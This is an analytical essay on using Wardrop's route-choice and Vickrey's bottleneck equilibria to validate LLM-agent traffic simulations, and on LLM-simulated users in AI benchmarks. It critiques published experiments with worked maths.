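# Can traffic equilibria validate LLM simulations of people, and of users in AI evaluation?

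## The two traffic equilibria and what it means to validate a simulation

A traffic equilibrium is a pattern of travel in which no traveller can do better by changing only their own plans. Transport research has two classical versions. The first concerns the choice between routes. John Glen Wardrop set it out in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), and planners have used it to forecast road traffic for decades. The second comes from the economist William Vickrey, whose 1969 model of how commuters choose when to leave for work is the classic account of the morning rush hour.

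In 2025 researchers began comparing these equilibria with traffic from simulations in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, makes the travellers' choices over many simulated working days. Whether a close match is evidence that the LLM stands in well for people depends on what else could have produced the same traffic. The same question arises when AI developers test customer-service assistants on customers simulated by LLMs and use the share of solved cases to estimate how the assistants would do with people.

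### Simulated travellers and simulated customers

An agent-based simulation is a computer model that simulates the choices of many individuals, called agents, to work out how a whole system behaves. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) uses the example of a flock of starlings. No bird leads and each responds only to its neighbours, but modelling the individual birds reproduces how the flock moves. Social scientists have used this approach since the early 1970s, when Thomas Schelling modelled how neighbourhoods segregate. In transport, the agents are travellers or households, who choose activities, departure times and routes in a simulated network of roads and transit lines. Traditionally, the modeller writes a formula or a set of fixed rules for those choices and fits it to local surveys and traffic records, which takes a lot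 of data.

An LLM agent is a simulated person whose choices come from prompting an LLM. Liu, Yang and Yin (2025) propose a design for simulated travellers in *Toward LLM-Agent-Based Modeling of Transportation Systems*. Each agent has a profile, written in ordinary language, that gives its age, job, income, home and traits such as a dislike of risk. It also has a memory, which holds detailed records of recent trips and a summary of older ones. Each simulated day, the program puts the profile, the memory and current road information into a prompt, extracts a departure time or a route from the LLM's reply, and passes it to a traffic simulator. The program then adds the resulting travel time to the memory. The modeller doesn't have to supply a formula for how travellers weigh a late arrival against a long queue, but nobody knows how the LLM weighs them instead. Liu and colleagues warn that training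 on human text does not guarantee human behaviour.

A simulated user is an LLM that plays the human user in a conversation with the AI assistant under test. Before LLMs, early simulated users were rule-based programs with a goal and an agenda of things still to do, according to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used modern benchmark with simulated users, tests AI agents on customer-service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. The benchmark has since gained a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools to use, as *J-tau* (2026) describes.

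For each task, the LLM simulating the user receives an instruction that the assistant never sees. In one task, the LLM plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief". At every turn, the LLM gets this instruction and the conversation so far and writes the customer's next message, until it produces a marker that ends the conversation. A program then checks that the shop's database matches the single correct final state and that the assistant's messages contained the required facts, in this case two sums of money. The task scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

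Mei Davis's behaviour affects that score only by changing the outcome, so the score doesn't directly measure whether she behaved like a person. *Flipping the Dialogue* notes that little work exists on judging whether simulators replicate what people do when they talk to assistants.

### Choosing a route

Suppose d drivers want to get from one place to another, and several routes join the two. Let h_r be the number of drivers on route r and c_r the time that route takes, which may rise as more drivers use it. The traffic is in user equilibrium, the modern name for Wardrop's condition, when the h_r add up to d and there is a single travel time u such that

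c_r = u on every route with h_r > 0, and c_r ≥ u on every route with h_r = 0.

In user equilibrium, every used route takes equal time and no unused route is quicker, so no driver gains by switching alone. *Transportation Network Analysis*, a graduate textbook (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025), derives this from two assumptions, that each driver wants the quickest route and that each knows how long every route takes. If one used route were slower than another, drivers would switch to the quicker one, speeding up the first and slowing down the second until the times were equal. The textbook treats full knowledge as a fair approximation for commuters, who make the same trip every day, but a poor one for tourists in a national park.

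One of its examples has 30 drivers and two roads. Road A takes 50 minutes however many cars are on it. Road B is shorter but clogs up: with x cars it takes 45 + x minutes. If everybody took road B the trip would last 75 minutes, so some drivers must be on A, and if nobody took B it would offer 45 minutes, so some must be on B. With both roads in use the times have to agree:

45 + x = 50, so x = 5.

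Five drivers take road B, 25 take road A, and all of them need 50 minutes. Suppose the authorities improve road B so that it takes 40 + x/2 minutes with x drivers on it. Fifteen drivers then switch from A, which brings the new equilibrium to x = 20. The extra traffic cancels the improvement, and everybody still needs 50 minutes. Transport researchers call this the Knight–Pigou–Downs paradox, and planners want behavioural models to predict effects like it. A forecast that assumed nobody would switch roads would have predicted a trip of 42.5 minutes for the five drivers on B.

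In the example, travel times can differ slightly even when no driver would gain by switching roads. If four cars take the original road B, they need 49 minutes and the other 26 drivers need 50. A driver who moved from A to B would be the fifth car there and would still need 50. The theory avoids such cases by treating traffic as a fluid that can be divided into fractions of a car. One car hardly matters in a city, but it is a visible share of the traffic in an LLM simulation with a few dozen agents, so a result that is off by one or two agents should not count as a failure.

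### Choosing when to leave

Vickrey's model has no choice of route. N identical commuters use one road to work and all want to arrive at the same time, t*. The road has a bottleneck that lets through at most s cars an hour, and commuters who reach it when it is busy wait in a queue. The rest of the drive takes everyone equally long, so it can be ignored. Each hour in the queue costs a commuter α, each hour of arriving early costs β, and each hour of arriving late costs γ. The gap between actual and desired arrival is called the schedule delay. According to *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity* (2026), Vickrey derived β as the value of an hour at home minus that of an hour at work before t*, and γ as the value of an hour at work after t* minus that of an hour at home.

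In equilibrium, every departure time that anybody chooses has the same total cost, and no other departure time has a lower one. *Time-Equitable Dynamic Tolling Scheme For Single Bottlenecks* (Helsel, Pandey and Boyles, 2020) uses this as the definition. Total costs are equal for the same reason that the two roads equalised. The commuters are identical, so if leaving at 8:10 had a lower total cost than leaving at 7:50, some of the 7:50 people would move to 8:10, and the queue there would grow until the advantage had gone. Longer queueing therefore offsets the benefit of arriving at a better time.

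The whole solution follows from this, beginning with the first and the last commuter. The first meets no queue, since nobody is ahead. The last meets none either, because if a queue were still standing, he or she could leave later, reach the bottleneck just as it cleared, and arrive at the same moment with less waiting. Between the two the bottleneck is never idle. An idle moment would let somebody through with no queue and a smaller schedule delay than the first or last commuter has, which would be cheaper than what everyone else pays. So N cars pass at the full rate s, and this takes N/s hours:

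t_last − t_first = N/s.

The first commuter's only cost is earliness and the last one's only cost is lateness, and the two costs must be equal:

β(t* − t_first) = γ(t_last − t*).

Solving the two equations gives the arrival window,

t_first = t* − (γ/(β+γ)) · N/s and t_last = t* + (β/(β+γ)) · N/s,

and putting either time back into the cost gives what every commuter pays:

c = (βγ/(β+γ)) · N/s.

The departure rates take one more step. Picture two early commuters, the second arriving one minute after the first. The second is a minute closer to t* and so saves a minute's worth of β. Since the total costs are equal, he or she must have queued longer, by β/α of a minute, and therefore left home only 1 − β/α minutes after the first. The cars that pass the bottleneck in one minute thus set out within 1 − β/α minutes, and the departure rate is

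s/(1 − β/α) = sα/(α − β).

Among late commuters, someone who arrives a minute after another has queued γ/α of a minute less, and so left 1 + γ/α minutes later. Their departure rate is therefore sα/(α + γ). The rate switches from fast to slow when the commuter who will arrive exactly at t* departs, and that commuter sits through the longest queue, c/α hours. All this requires α > β. Otherwise, as Helsel and colleagues point out, commuters would rather sit in traffic than get to work early.

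Suppose 1,200 commuters want to be at work at 9:00 and must pass a bottleneck that lets through 600 cars an hour, so the rush lasts two hours. An hour of queuing costs a commuter $20, an hour of being early costs $10, and an hour of being late costs $30. The first commuter arrives at 7:30, ninety minutes early, at a cost of $15. The last arrives at 9:30, half an hour late, also at a cost of $15. The one who arrives at 9:00 leaves at 8:15 and queues for 45 minutes, which costs $15 too. Until 8:15, commuters set out at 1,200 an hour, twice what the road can carry, and after that at 240 an hour.

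Two features of the solution matter for any test that uses it. First, α affects only the departures and the length of the queue, not the arrival window or the common cost, so a simulation can get the arrival times right and still be wrong about how much commuters mind waiting. Second, arrivals come at the steady rate s because that is the road's capacity. The commuters' preferences determine where the two-hour window lies around 9:00, but any group that kept the bottleneck busy for two hours would arrive evenly across some such window.

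Boyles and colleagues show that if commuters set out at a constant rate s over the same two hours, the queue disappears and everyone still arrives when they did before, but the total cost halves, in this example from $18,000 to $9,000. A toll that rises and falls with the former cost of queueing makes this pattern an equilibrium, so arrival times are the same with and without the toll.

These formulas also treat commuters as a continuous quantity. *Stability analysis of a departure time choice problem with atomic vehicle models* (2024) establishes the link for a finite number of commuters, using a slightly relaxed equilibrium in which nobody can save more than a small amount by changing their departure time.

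### Why modellers want a known answer

Most LLM simulations of social life have no such benchmark. In a simulated town whose residents chat, make friends and pass on news, nobody can calculate beforehand how many friendships should exist after a week. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, Liu, Yang and Yin (2025) give the difficulty of validating open-ended scenarios as their reason for running the first LLM test of the bottleneck model. Researchers mostly validate such scenarios using historical data, human ratings or the LLM's consistency with itself.

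The fallbacks are often weak. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations that use LLM agents and found that 22 relied mainly on subjective validation. The researchers, paid raters or another LLM judged the output believable, or the researchers recognised a familiar social pattern in it. Fifteen of the 35 had no other validation. Most rested on a single run. When researchers did compare simulations with human data, the resemblance tended to be weaker. In one simulation of Reddit, an early like or dislike swayed later voters, as it does among people, but the agents followed earlier votes more strongly than people do.

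The field has grown since that April 2025 review, but the complaint persists. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls validation methods for such simulations "nascent", and *ABSClaw* (2026) lists validation among the field's persistent challenges, along with connecting individual behaviour to collective outcomes.

A traffic equilibrium is a better test than believability because it gives an exact number before the simulation starts, so the result doesn't depend on how generous a rater is. But it still compares the simulation with a theory. Larooij and Törnberg observe that checking a new model against an older one is only as good as the evidence for the older one, and it takes experiments with people to find out how closely real commuters follow either equilibrium. An LLM may also have seen the morning-commute problem in its training text, so agents that reach the equilibrium may partly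 be reproducing the textbook answer.

### Four things to check

A simulation can agree with its target in at least four ways, and it can have one kind of agreement without the others.

| What to check | On the two roads | With simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate outcome | Do five of the 30 drivers take road B? | Does the assistant solve the same share of tasks as with people? |
| Dynamics | How many drivers change road from one day to the next, and does this die down? | Does the conversation unfold turn by turn as it does with people? |
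| Individual choices | Who takes road B, and how do drivers differ from one another? | Does each simulated customer word things, forget things and lose patience as some actual person would? |
| Response to an intervention | After the improvement, do fifteen drivers move over? | If a different assistant takes over, does the success rate change as it would with people? |

An equilibrium provides evidence mainly on the first row. It can also provide evidence on the fourth if somebody changes the road and solves the model again. It describes where traffic settles, not how it gets there, so the second row needs other evidence. It provides almost no evidence on the third, because the theory assumes that all drivers are alike. Yet Liu and colleagues, in their framework for transport models, ask that agents not only produce correct traffic but also have the activity patterns of comparable travellers,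 make the choices that people make under comparable conditions, and learn from experience as people do. LLM agents also have a known weakness in representing individual differences. Reviews cited in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* report that the agents drift towards an "average persona", which could leave the mean of a population about right but its variety badly wrong.

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) argues that success in the first row hardly carries over to the fourth. It separates a model's ability to reproduce a pattern from the plausibility of the mechanism that produces it. Its example, from the philosopher Carl Craver, is a slide rule, which multiplies correctly using two sticks with logarithmic scales but is not a model of how most people multiply. A simulation that reproduces a pattern without a plausible mechanism may still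 forecast well in conditions like those already observed, but the paper holds that it cannot be a guide to what happens when somebody intervenes. It also finds that LLM simulations are often validated by their ability to reproduce patterns and then used to answer questions about interventions.

Taken strictly, this seems too severe. A black box that has correctly forecast the effects of ten tolls deserves some trust about an eleventh, however it works inside. Zhao and colleagues accept that comparing a simulation with observed outcomes may be enough to validate it where such outcomes exist. They are right that a match with traffic on an undisturbed road doesn't justify confidence in a forecast about a toll nobody has tried.

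Which rows matter therefore depends on what the simulation is for. Under a standard definition in the simulation literature, which Larooij and Törnberg take from Robert Sargent, a model is valid if its output is accurate enough for its "intended purpose". A planner who just wants to predict next month's traffic on an unchanged road may need only the first row. Developers who test AI assistants usually need more, because they run simulated users to compare one assistant with another, or an old version with a new one. A new assistant changes the customer's surroundings, much as a toll changes a driver's. Even if simulated customers matched the human success rate perfectly with last year's assistant, they might not respond to this year's as people will.

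## Forty LLM commuters at a bottleneck

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues ran the first experiment to compare LLM agents with Vickrey's model. It put 40 simulated commuters on a single road for 40 days. They all had the same origin and destination, and all started work at 9:00. The drive takes 30 minutes on an empty road, and a bottleneck lets through one vehicle a minute. Each minute of travel counts against a commuter three times as much as a minute of being early, and each minute of being late counts ten times as much.

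The agents never communicate, and each remembers only its own trips. The prompt instructs the LLM to reason step by step about its recent trips, pick a departure time, imagine how the day would turn out and revise the choice if necessary. It also includes a reminder that other commuters are adjusting too, so the peak may move. Liu and colleagues call this part "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for understanding that others have thoughts of their own. The prompt also gives the agent inertia, a reluctance to change its departure time unless it has to. But it instructs an agent that has met congestion and wants to avoid it to make a large change, because a small one won't help. Liu and colleagues accept this contradiction, arguing that real commuters face it too.

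### The case for a match

In the first ten days, three quarters of the agents' departures fell between 8:15 and 8:30, and 43 per cent of their arrivals were late. In the last ten days, 97.5 per cent of departures fell between 8:00 and 8:15, and 16 per cent of arrivals were late. The agents now arrived at a roughly even rate from 8:30 to 9:07. For this road and these costs, the bottleneck model predicts an even rate from 8:24 to 9:04. Liu and colleagues call the two distributions "very close", and in their framework paper a month later they describe the agents as "converging to near equilibrium".

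This claim has some support. Each of the 40 agents decided separately, using only its own trips, yet the resulting rush was within six minutes of the theory at one end and three minutes at the other. The agents also left too late at first for the traffic they were causing, then learned to leave earlier.

### What the road does by itself

The problem is that the agents determined little of the arrival pattern. A busy bottleneck spaces arrivals evenly whatever the commuters intend, so any 40 cars that keep this one busy will arrive at one a minute over about 40 minutes. The commuters determine only when the rush begins, so comparing the two distributions amounts to comparing two times, 8:30 and 8:24.

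As an extreme case, all 40 agents could leave home at the same moment, shortly before 7:54. They then reach the bottleneck together and pass it one by one, so they arrive evenly from 8:24 to 9:04. Those arrival times match the benchmark exactly, but the agents are far from equilibrium. Costs here are measured in minutes of earliness and exclude the 30-minute drive that everyone makes. The first driver through does not queue and arrives 36 minutes early, at a cost of 36. The last queues for 40 minutes, at three units a minute, and arrives almost four minutes late, at ten units a minute, for a total cost of 156. In equilibrium, each driver's cost would be 36.4. The last driver could have left home at 8:34, met no queue and still arrived at 9:04, which would have cut the cost from 156 to 36.

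A less extreme rule comes even closer to what the agents did. If 40 commuters each picked a random time to leave between 8:00 and 8:15, with no memory and no preference about being late, they would arrive at a nearly even rate from about 8:30 to 9:10.

The same arrivals are also compatible with the best possible use of the road, since the toll that Boyles and colleagues describe removes the queue without changing anybody's arrival time. (A toll set to raise as much revenue as possible can eliminate the queue too, according to *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (2026), which works with a version of the model in which commuters may take transit instead.) For the 40 agents, the bottleneck formulas give three ways of producing identical arrivals:

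| Pattern | Departures from home | Longest queue | Cost to each commuter | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal toll | One a minute from 7:54 to 8:34 | None | 0 to 36, plus the toll | 18, plus the toll |
| Equilibrium | Three every two minutes until 8:18, then about one every four minutes until 8:34 | 12 minutes | 36 for everyone | 36 |
| Everyone leaves at once | All just before 7:54 | 40 minutes | 36 to 156 | 78 |

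So arrival times are not enough to distinguish between a perfectly managed road, an ordinary rush hour, and a stampede. A planner estimating how much a toll would save would get three different answers from simulations of these three cases, even though all three had passed the arrival test.

The start of the rush does carry some information about behaviour, and the three-minute error at the end of the rush matters more than the six-minute error at the start. In equilibrium the first and last commuters have the same cost. Among the agents, one who arrives at 8:30 without queueing has a cost of 30, while one who arrives at 9:07 has a cost of 70 before counting any time in the queue. The late agent could have left a little before 8:00, ahead of nearly everyone, and had a cost of about 31. If a rush from 8:30 to 9:07 were an equilibrium, its commuters would mind lateness about four times as much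 as earliness (30 divided by 7), but the experiment's ratio was ten. The share of late arrivals is also too high, at 16 per cent for the agents against 9 per cent in equilibrium. These errors are not disastrous for a first attempt, but they are larger than the clock times suggest.

### When the agents left home

Departure times show commuters' behaviour most clearly, because the bottleneck does not restrict when people leave home. Liu and colleagues give no benchmark for departures, but one can be calculated from the formulas. In equilibrium, departures begin just before 7:54 at 1.5 a minute, one and a half times the road's capacity. This rate lasts until 8:18, when the commuter who will arrive exactly at 9:00 leaves. It then falls to 0.23 a minute until departures end at 8:34. The first column of figures below groups these calculated departures into the quarter-hours used in the published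 results. The other columns give the experiment's own percentages, rounded.

| Left home | Equilibrium | Days 1–10 | Days 11–20 | Days 21–30 | Days 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:45–8:00 | 24 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 8:00–8:15 | 56 | 18 | 80 | 97 | 97.5 |
| 8:15–8:30 | 18 | 75 | 19.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8:30–8:45 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last ten days, about 41 per cent of the agents (16 or 17 of the 40) would have had to leave in a different quarter-hour to reproduce the equilibrium. For arrivals, the figure is 15 per cent, or six agents.

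The agents' departures are more concentrated than the equilibrium allows, even if the equilibrium is shifted along the clock to match their rush. Equilibrium departures never exceed 1.5 a minute, so no 15-minute period, whenever it starts, can contain more than 56 per cent of them. The agents made 97.5 per cent of their departures in one such period. On an average day, that meant 39 cars set out within 15 minutes, but the last could get through the bottleneck no sooner than 38 minutes after the first. The last car must therefore have queued for at least 23 minutes, about twice the longest wait in equilibrium.

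The published arrivals exceed the bottleneck's stated capacity. At 60 cars an hour, it can pass 15 in a quarter of an hour, or 37.5 per cent of the 40. In the last ten days, 39.5 per cent of the agents arrived between 8:30 and 8:45, and 43.75 per cent, or 17.5 cars, between 8:45 and 9:00. The cause may be how the simulator rounds or how the arrivals were sorted; Liu and colleagues do not comment on it. The departures would still not fit equilibrium if the true capacity were 70 an hour, because equilibrium would then allow at most 66 per cent of them in any quarter of an hour.

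The table also casts doubt on the word "converging". Measured by quarter-hours, the departures came closest to equilibrium in days 11 to 20, when about a quarter of the agents were in the wrong quarter-hour, and then moved away again. Each column pools ten days, so it can look more spread out than any single morning was, for example if everyone left at 8:20 on some days and at 8:10 on others. That doubt doesn't apply to the later columns, which show that the agents settled into leaving close together. Liu and colleagues describe the final departures as resembling a normal distribution, or bell curve, whereas the model has two flat stretches, one high and one low.

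In Vickrey's equilibrium, identical commuters have to leave at different times. Each does equally well leaving at any time between 7:54 and 8:34, so none has a reason to prefer 7:58 to 8:12, yet the group has to cover the whole period in the right proportions. Agents that share an LLM, a prompt and much the same experience tend to give much the same answer, which would explain the bunching. Liu and colleagues write in their framework paper that LLMs give uniform, repetitive replies because they favour the most probable continuation, and that raising the "temperature", the setting that makes an LLM's output more random, does not produce as much variation as real travellers show. In the bottleneck experiment, agents sometimes noticed the congestion but failed to change their departure time, which Liu and colleagues say helped identical agents make different choices.

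A test on the mean would have missed all this, because the average departure in equilibrium is at about 8:08 and the middle of the quarter-hour the agents chose most often is 8:07:30. However, the bunching is mild evidence that the agents weren't reproducing the solution to the morning-commute problem from their training text, since their departures would then probably have matched the equilibrium more closely.

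### How much of the convergence came from the prompt

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to see what each contributed. Without the reminder that others are adjusting too, agents left earlier, met congestion and left earlier again, until departures were concentrated early in the morning and average travel times had grown. Without inertia, agents overreacted to every delay, left far too much spare time, and settled more slowly or, in some cases, never. Liu and colleagues describe these results without giving figures and acknowledge that the tests were not comprehensive. They also do not name the LLM or report repeat runs.

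The inertia may be more than a convenient fix, because bottleneck models struggle to reach equilibrium without something to stabilise them. *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity* reviews studies in which simulated commuters keep shifting towards departure times that suit them better and never settle. It then proves that a broad class of such rules is unstable even when commuters differ in how much they mind being early or late, contrary to the paper's initial expectation that these differences would help. Real traffic is fairly stable from day to day, after allowing for weekdays, seasons and accidents. So either the basic model leaves out something important, or people adjust in some way that these rules do not capture, for which inertia is a reasonable candidate.

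But according to the same review, rules with limited rationality can settle on patterns far from equilibrium, which looks very much like what happened to the 40 agents. *Stability analysis of a departure time choice problem with atomic vehicle models* suggests where they may have got stuck. It proves that self-interested changes can lead to equilibrium from any starting point if they come in a suitable order. The earliest commuter has to move to the earliest equilibrium departure time, and the others then have to settle behind, one after another from the front, and stay there. On this road the earliest time is 7:54, but the share of agents leaving before 8:00 never exceeded 1.25 per cent in any ten-day period, so the others had no front of the queue to settle behind.

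Other modellers have stabilised the traffic with a mechanism outside the LLM. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, Sun and Li (2025) found that simulated route choices kept fluctuating when the LLM made the whole decision. In their alternative, the LLM only judges which options have worked well, and a formula then raises the probability of those options by a step that shrinks as the days pass. Because the shrinking step plainly makes the daily changes die down whatever the LLM's judgments, the stability is unlikely to be mistaken for a finding about LLMs. The traffic pattern the simulation settles into can still count as evidence.

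The prompts of Liu and colleagues should be judged the same way. If a modeller includes inertia because the simulation would not settle without it, the settling no longer counts as an independent success. It would count if the strength of the inertia came from other data, such as records of how often people change their departure time after a delay. Liu and colleagues used a deliberately vague instruction and report that it was enough for the LLM to understand, but nobody can tell from it how the agents' reluctance to change compares with people's. This might never matter on an undisturbed road, but after a new toll or a lane closure, the strength of the inertia determines how many commuters respond and how fast.

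*AgenticMobility* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger simulation without that prompt, in which 11,793 LLM travellers chose routes and departure times for 100 days in MATSim, an established traffic simulator. Averaged over the run, about 29 per cent of them changed their departure time from one day to the next, and on average they left 35 minutes earlier than their original plans. Overall, they spent 20 per cent less time in cars than MATSim's conventional agents did in a separate run, though each set-up was run only once. In a related run, one traveller expected at 9:00 arrived at 9:11. The next day it left at 5:57, the earliest time on offer, and arrived at 6:34. The day after, it left at 5:57 again. Xiao and colleagues present this case to show that their records can trace a decision, not as typical behaviour, but averages over thousands of trips would not show how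 many others were like it. They also note that a match with aggregate traffic does not identify the mechanism behind it, because different agents can produce similar traffic.

### Statistics that would be harder to match

The most direct check is to calculate how much each agent would have saved each day with the best other departure time, if everyone else's choice stayed the same. The simulator can do this without human data. The saving is zero in equilibrium, or close to zero with only 40 cars. When everyone leaves just before 7:54, it is at least 120 for the last driver. This check tests the definition of equilibrium, while an arrival histogram tests one of its consequences. The next checks are the departure profile and the longest queue, and the records of Liu and colleagues' experiment would contain everything needed for both.

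Changing the costs would show whether the agents' preferences affect their behaviour. If being late cost the same as being early, the equilibrium rush would move from 8:24–9:04 to 8:40–9:20. It would still last 40 minutes, so any group that keeps the bottleneck busy would get the length right, but only agents that respond to the new costs would move the start by 16 minutes. Halving the cost of travel time instead should leave arrivals unchanged but double the rate at which early commuters set out, from 1.5 to 3 a minute. Each test should also include a simple baseline, such as commuters who leave at random within a fixed quarter of an hour, because a statistic that the baseline also matches is not evidence about the LLM.

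Both of these tests compare the agents with theory. They don't show whether the agents value time as people do, and there the average can again mislead. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) compared how much GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would pay to save travel time with figures for travellers in the United States. The amounts were similar, but the LLM's varied less than people's. Real rush hours spread out partly because some people dislike waiting more than others, so a population of such agents could have the right average dislike of queueing and still bunch. The variation across agents therefore needs its own check, as does the share who change their departure time after a bad day.

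A toll would combine several of these. It would equal the equilibrium cost of queueing, which is zero for the first and last arrivals and equivalent to 36 minutes of earliness for arriving at 9:00. With this toll, Vickrey's model predicts that 16, 37.5, 37.5 and 9 per cent of the agents will leave in the four quarter-hours from 7:45. To match this, agents that had been leaving almost all at once between 8:00 and 8:15 would have to spread their departures over 40 minutes in response to the price alone.

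## Why a correct split between two routes says little about the drivers

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also tested LLM agents against Wardrop's user equilibrium. Forty agents chose between two routes to work every day for 20 days. With f₁ drivers on route 1 and f₂ on route 2, the trips take

t₁ = 20 + 3f₁ and t₂ = 40 + f₂ minutes.

Route 1 is quicker when empty, but each extra car adds three times as much delay there as on route 2. If f₁ of the 40 drivers take route 1, the times are equal when 20 + 3f₁ = 40 + (40 − f₁), which gives 15 drivers on route 1, 25 on route 2 and a trip of 65 minutes for everyone. As in the bottleneck experiment, the agents relied on their memories of past travel times, and the prompt gave them a tendency to keep the same route.

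On day 1 the 40 drivers had no experience, and all of them took route 1. The trip lasted 140 minutes. Some then tried route 2 while others stayed on route 1. After six days of adjustment the split was 15 and 25, and it did not change after that.

This result is clearer than the bottleneck one, where three very different rush hours fit the same arrival times. Here the only equilibrium has 15 of the 40 drivers on route 1. With 16 on route 1, one of them could cut the trip from 68 minutes to 65 by switching, and with 14, a driver on route 2 could cut it from 66 to 65. Random choice would rarely produce this split. If each driver tossed a coin, exactly 15 would end up on route 1 on fewer than 4 per cent of days. So the agents did respond to travel times, but we can infer almost nothing else about them from the split.

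### Who is on which route

There are about 40 billion ways to choose which 15 of 40 named drivers take route 1, and all of them give the same 65 minutes. Liu and colleagues' agents had no distinct personas, so it didn't matter which of them took which route. It would matter in a simulation with rich and poor commuters, because only the drivers who use route 1 would pay a toll on it.

The split doesn't determine the switching rate either. The same 15 drivers might take route 1 every morning, or all 15 might swap with 15 drivers from route 2 each day, so that 30 of the 40 drivers, or 75 per cent, change route daily. Liu and colleagues write that their agents stopped switching once the travel times were equal because they realised that a switch would only slow the other route down. But the daily totals plotted in the paper would look the same at any switching rate from 0 to 75 per cent.

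In larger networks, even the number of drivers on each route is uncertain. Boyles and colleagues prove that if every road gets slower with each extra car, only one set of traffic volumes on the individual roads is an equilibrium. But a route is a chain of roads, and drivers can be divided among the routes in different ways that produce the same volumes on every road. In their example, 60 drivers travel along two stretches in a row, with a choice of two roads on each. In equilibrium, one stretch has 30 drivers on each road, and the other has 40 on one road and 20 on the other. The four routes could be carrying 20, 10, 20 and 10 drivers, or 30, 0, 10 and 20, or any weighted average of the two patterns.

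Planners need to know the routes to judge whether a new freeway is fair, which depends on where its users come from and whose neighbourhood it harms. They also need the routes to estimate emissions, because a car pollutes more at the start of a trip, while its engine is cold. Planners usually pick the most probable pattern, assuming that drivers choose independently among equally quick routes. In the example, this pattern is 20, 10, 20 and 10. Boyles and colleagues know of little or no research that tests the assumption directly. An LLM simulation might help because it produces a full route for every traveller, but user equilibrium can't show whether those routes are right.

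### Why so many rules reach the same split

Many kinds of driver would arrive at 15 and 25, for a reason that has little to do with psychology. Imagine filling the two routes one car at a time, and noting how long the trip takes each car as it joins. The sum of these times is

Φ = [23 + 26 + … + (20 + 3f₁)] + [41 + 42 + … + (40 + f₂)].

Suppose 20 drivers are on each route, so that route 1 takes 80 minutes and route 2 takes 60. If one driver moves from route 1 to route 2, the trip takes 61 minutes and the driver saves 19. In the sum, a 61 replaces the 80, so Φ also falls by 19, from 2,040 to 2,021. Every possible move changes Φ by exactly as much as it changes the moving driver's time, so Φ falls whenever a driver saves time by switching. Φ can't keep falling forever, because there are only 41 possible splits. The switching therefore stops, but only when nobody can save time by moving, which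 happens at 15 and 25, where Φ is 1,985.

Φ is called a potential function, and a game that has one is a potential game. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) points out that route choice with congestion is a potential game. The argument assumes only that drivers switch routes one at a time and only to save time. It doesn't depend on how they remember past trips or whether they think about other drivers.

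When several drivers switch routes on the same day they can overshoot, but a crude rule still reaches equilibrium if it moves few enough of them at a time. Suppose that each day one driver leaves the slower route for every eight minutes by which it is slower, rounding up. Starting from 40, the number on route 1 falls to 27, 21, 18, 16 and then 15. This rule reaches equilibrium on day 6, about as fast as the LLM agents did, and stays there. Moving one driver for every 16 minutes delays equilibrium until day 10, and if one moves for every two minutes, the number on route 1 swings between 0 and 30 indefinitely. Liu and colleagues' prompt supplied the necessary restraint on switching in the form of inertia.

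More realistic learners can also reach equilibrium. *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational* (2023) models travellers who choose routes with some randomness, favouring those that have taken less time so far. Earlier models of this kind averaged past travel times, whereas this one adds them up. If one route is always two minutes slower, the average difference stays at two minutes, but the total reaches 40 minutes after 20 days, so even travellers who barely notice small differences eventually respond. The paper proves that such travellers reach Wardrop's equilibrium from any starting point, and uses this result to defend the equilibrium as a benchmark. The defence is good, but the result also means that reaching the equilibrium is weak evidence of how travellers think.

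Some learners do fail to reach equilibrium. Carissimo and colleagues simulated Q-learners, programs that keep a running score for each route, usually take the best-scoring one and occasionally pick at random. Their network has three routes. In equilibrium every driver takes the same route, with a travel time of 2, although splitting equally between the other two would reduce everyone's travel time to 1.5. Depending on how quickly the programs updated their scores, they either settled at the equilibrium or cycled, moving suddenly towards the better arrangement and then gradually back.

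### Traders who bid at random

Economists have been arguing about a similar problem since 1962, when Gary Becker showed that consumers who choose at random can still produce an orderly demand curve. As *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* explains, his consumers are equally likely to pick any combination of goods that uses up their budget. Someone with $12 to divide between apples and other goods will then spend $6 on apples on average. That buys six apples at $1 each but only three at $2, so demand falls as the price rises even though nobody is trying to get good value. According to Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, the economist Israel Kirzner replied that Becker hadn't eliminated rationality, since Becker's consumers still took prices as given. Even so, at least six later experiments on demand tested rational choice against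 the random chooser as the rival explanation.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, applied the idea to a whole market. Six buyers and six sellers traded in a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer had a private value for each unit of the good, and each seller had a private cost. The traders were business students in some markets and, in others, programs that named random prices between 1 and 200, with no memory or learning. One version of the program could name any price in that range, while the constrained version could not bid above its value or ask for less than its cost.

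The measure of success was efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders obtained. It was about 99 per cent in both the student markets and those with constrained random programs, according to Ladley's review of this research, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (2012). Unconstrained programs did worse. Sunder recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (2022) that the constrained strategy took one line of code, and that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain its success.

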